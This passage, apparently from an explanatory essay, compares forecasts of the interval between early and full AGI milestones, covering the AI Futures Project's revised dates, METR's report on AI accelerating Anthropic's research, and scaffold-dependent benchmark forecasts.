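METR (2026) had already criticised the use of such a survey in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size, the wording and people's difficulty in judging their own speed. Kokotajlo allows for some of these problems by using five months instead of two.

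AI Futures Project also estimates the Automated Coder's date from company revenue and from METR's time horizons. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat reassuring. The agreement would be more impressive if different people had chosen the inputs. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs but admits it may still have favoured its existing views.

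Once the Automated Coder exists, AI writes all the code, but people may still be better at choosing which experiments to run, an ability the group calls research taste. The interval depends mainly on how quickly AI acquires research taste. The August version of the model also includes the time needed to train a new system before anyone benefits from a better algorithm, which makes very short intervals less likely.

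The forecasters then adjust the model's output by judgement, and some of these adjustments are large. Brendan Halstead, one of the three forecasters, caps the interval from the Automated Coder to TED-AI because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip development. For each simulated future, he draws the cap at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. In a quarter of the futures he also sets a minimum of six months, to allow for research steps that the model leaves out. These corrections are sensible, but they mean his final interval partly reflects limits he chose himself.

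### How the AI Futures dates have moved

In its December 2025 version, the model's representative dates were May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, as Isshiki (2026) reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. The gap was a little over three years. The forecasters' own medians have since moved much earlier:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
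| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row is for a harder milestone, so the change since April is bigger than it looks. Lifland's previous median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was about 2030.

Part of the April change came from a lower estimate of what the Automated Coder requires. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the necessary 80% time horizon from three years to one. If time horizons double every four months, this alone brings the milestone forward by about six months.

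The November forecasts come from a post that Mowshowitz quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. All the forecasters expected the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. TED-AI can do top-level research by definition, so it shouldn't arrive before the Superhuman AI Researcher. If TED-AI arrives before 2028, both milestones fall within about 14 months of the forecast, unless a company already has a Superhuman AI Researcher in secret. The forecasters must therefore give at least a 35% to 65% chance that the interval will be shorter than that.

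Forecasters with very similar views can still expect different intervals. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave dates close to Lifland's but expected a longer interval, with the Automated Coder arriving somewhat sooner and TED-AI somewhat later. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one appeared by the end of 2028.

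Since August 2026, the AI Futures forecasts have assumed that companies develop AI as fast as they technically can. The group had not made this clear before, and some of its forecasters had assumed the opposite, so the earlier dates may not be strictly comparable with the newer ones. The assumption matters more than it did a year ago because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has now called for a slower pace. A pause between the two stages would make the interval longer than forecast, even if the model were exactly right.

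### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The November forecasts moved mainly because of a METR report on Anthropic, published on 5 November after an 11-week investigation. METR examined the company's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. It compared how fast scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index had grown before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Overall, METR judged that the pace on well-specified tasks had doubled, though it did not rule out a factor anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

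METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called this estimate very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Staff still use the models mostly as assistants, and people remain in charge of the research.

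The speed of the whole company is very different from the productivity its employees report. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, a researcher who finishes her own tasks 12 times faster may still have to wait for experiments to run or for a colleague to make a decision.

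There are several reasons to doubt the headline figure. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate general progress, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The result also depends on unreleased models. An earlier Anthropic document gave an estimate of about 1.7, and adding newer internal models raised it to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump, at Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate.

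Outsiders can't settle this and have to rely on METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, so there is no obvious financial reason to distrust it.

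Naam thinks much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding doesn't necessarily contradict METR, since money also buys staff, data and small experiments, none of which count as training compute, but it makes the 80% figure harder to accept without seeing the evidence.

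AI can also speed up research without creating a self-sustaining loop. Suppose each improvement doubles the speed of research, and the first takes a year to find. If each improvement needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third just under seven, and progress accelerates until some other limit stops it. If each needs three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down even though AI makes research faster every time. A single comparison between two periods can't distinguish these cases. METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times.

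Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025) describes a slow scenario in which AI speeds up the search for new ideas "by only a factor of two" and has still not transformed the world by 2035. AI handles neat, self-contained problems in this scenario, while people do everything else. Other parts of the scenario already look wrong, such as agents remaining mostly disappointing past 2030. But METR's number fits the slow scenario as well as the fast one, so a factor of two does little to settle which is right. The scenarios differ in whether that number keeps rising.

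### Separate forecasts for simple and elaborate scaffolds

Most forecasts of the interval don't state how good the scaffold will be. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made one forecast for agents with little elicitation and another for agents with a lot. Their method has two steps. They first fit a straight line that predicts a leading model's Elo rating from its release date. (The rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.) They then fit an S-shaped curve that predicts a benchmark score from the rating:

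rating = a × date + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c × rating + d)))

They tested six methods on older data, fitting each to earlier models and predicting the scores of later ones. The method described here had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for leading models, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from the date. One other method was slightly more accurate but needed data that is often unavailable for new models.

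For the low-elicitation forecast, they ran 17 models in a simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor, and stopped each run after 50 messages or two million tokens. For the high-elicitation forecast, they added the best results from public leaderboards. The difference was already large, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. These are the forecasts they made in February 2025:

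| | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 54% | 87% |
| Date of 90% on SWE-bench Verified | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), January 2026 | 55% | 66% |
| Date of 90% on Cybench | June 2027 | December 2026 |

Better elicitation brings the 90% date forward by 22 months on SWE-bench Verified but only six on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues think the difference on Cybench is small because people had put much less work into scaffolds for it.

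The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified was a little too high. When OpenAI published its audit in February 2026, the best score was 80.9%, six points below the forecast for January. The forecasters had warned that their forecasts might instead be too low, because reasoning models had only just appeared.

The benchmark probably explains much of the error. The forecast curve assumes that scores can reach 100%, but because of the faulty tests that OpenAI found, an agent that solved every problem without having seen the answers might score only about 84%. The forecast could therefore have missed the score even if it was right about the agents' abilities. The low forecast of 54% is harder to grade because it describes a 2026 model in that scaffold with those limits.

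The 22 months matter more to a two-stage forecast than the six-point error, because they are longer than the 14 months models would take to go from a one-month to a one-year horizon at the recent pace. If a forecaster starts the interval when the best scaffold passes the lower threshold and ends it when a simple scaffold passes the higher one, the interval could more than double with the same assumptions about the models.

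### Arguments for a long or a short interval

Robotics is the most common reason to expect a long interval. It matters a great deal if full AGI is defined as in Metaculus's strong question, but much less for purely cognitive milestones such as TED-AI or Legg's full AGI. However, some people think that even scientific progress depends on learning by doing throughout the economy, as 80,000 Hours explains. If they are right, an AI without a body would run out of useful things to learn from, and slow progress in robotics would delay the cognitive milestones too.

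Malcolm Murray, a contributor to the International AI Safety Report, expects the "enormous inertia" of the real world to delay complete social change, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. He may well be right, but slow adoption lengthens the interval only if full AGI is defined as requiring deployment.

Forecasters can disagree about both the definition of reliability and the facts. They must decide how often an agent has to succeed before it counts as full AGI, and that choice can change the date by years. They could track how quickly agents actually become reliable by extrapolating the 80% horizon separately.

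The disagreement about lasting learning is almost entirely factual. Newman thought in January 2025 that AGI needed several more breakthroughs, probably including lasting learning. The two years from GPT-4 to the reasoning model o3 had produced only one, so he expected the rest to take at least four years. 80,000 Hours thinks that new drivers of progress, such as reasoning models, come along every year or two, while more fundamental advances, such as the neural network design behind language models, take about ten. The interval could therefore be short if lasting learning needs only a new driver of progress, and long if it needs a more fundamental advance. Larger models with longer context windows might also get far enough without either.

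The best argument for a short interval is that AI may automate AI research before it can do most other work, because coding and maths, its strongest skills, are a large part of that research. A company could run millions of copies of a capable model, each reading papers and testing ideas in small experiments. 80,000 Hours estimates that this could produce three to five years of progress in less than a year, and could take a system from slightly short of AGI to far beyond it within months. The AI systems doing the research would then have to solve the problem of missing abilities, such as lasting learning. This argument fails if research taste is one of the missing abilities, or if the experiments need more computing power than the company has.

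The interval may also depend on when it starts. Computing power for AI is growing about threefold a year, but 80,000 Hours expects this growth to slow around 2030, as AI chips take up most of the world's advanced chip production and training runs begin to cost trillions of dollars. Several years of rapid growth would follow a proto-AGI that arrived in 2027, but if it arrived in 2031, full AGI might take much longer, unless the proto-AGI was already good enough at research to make up for the slower growth in hardware.

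Many of the published intervals measure different things:

| Forecast | Start | End | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, December 2025 | Typical human abilities | The full range of human abilities | 3 to 6 years |
| Horizon extrapolation | Month-long software tasks | Year-long software tasks | 14 to 25 months |
| Davidson, 2023 | 20% of cognitive tasks | All cognitive tasks | About 3 years |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | All AI research | Top experts' level at virtually everything | At least a 35–65% chance of under 14 months |

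TED-AI and Legg's full AGI mean nearly the same thing, so comparing their forecast dates helps separate disagreements about definitions from disagreements about facts. Legg's forecast implies full AGI in the early 2030s, while the AI Futures forecasters now give TED-AI a substantial chance of arriving before 2028. The different starting points can't explain that difference, so Legg and the AI Futures forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve.

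The gap between the AI Futures forecast and Legg's is also recent. In December 2025 the AI Futures model put superintelligence in July 2034, near the end of Legg's range for full AGI, so the two forecasts were then fairly close. Legg's figures date from the same month, and he may have changed his mind since. The AI Futures forecasters revised their forecast mostly because of METR's report on Anthropic, so their short interval depends heavily on one investigation of one company and on evidence the public can't see.
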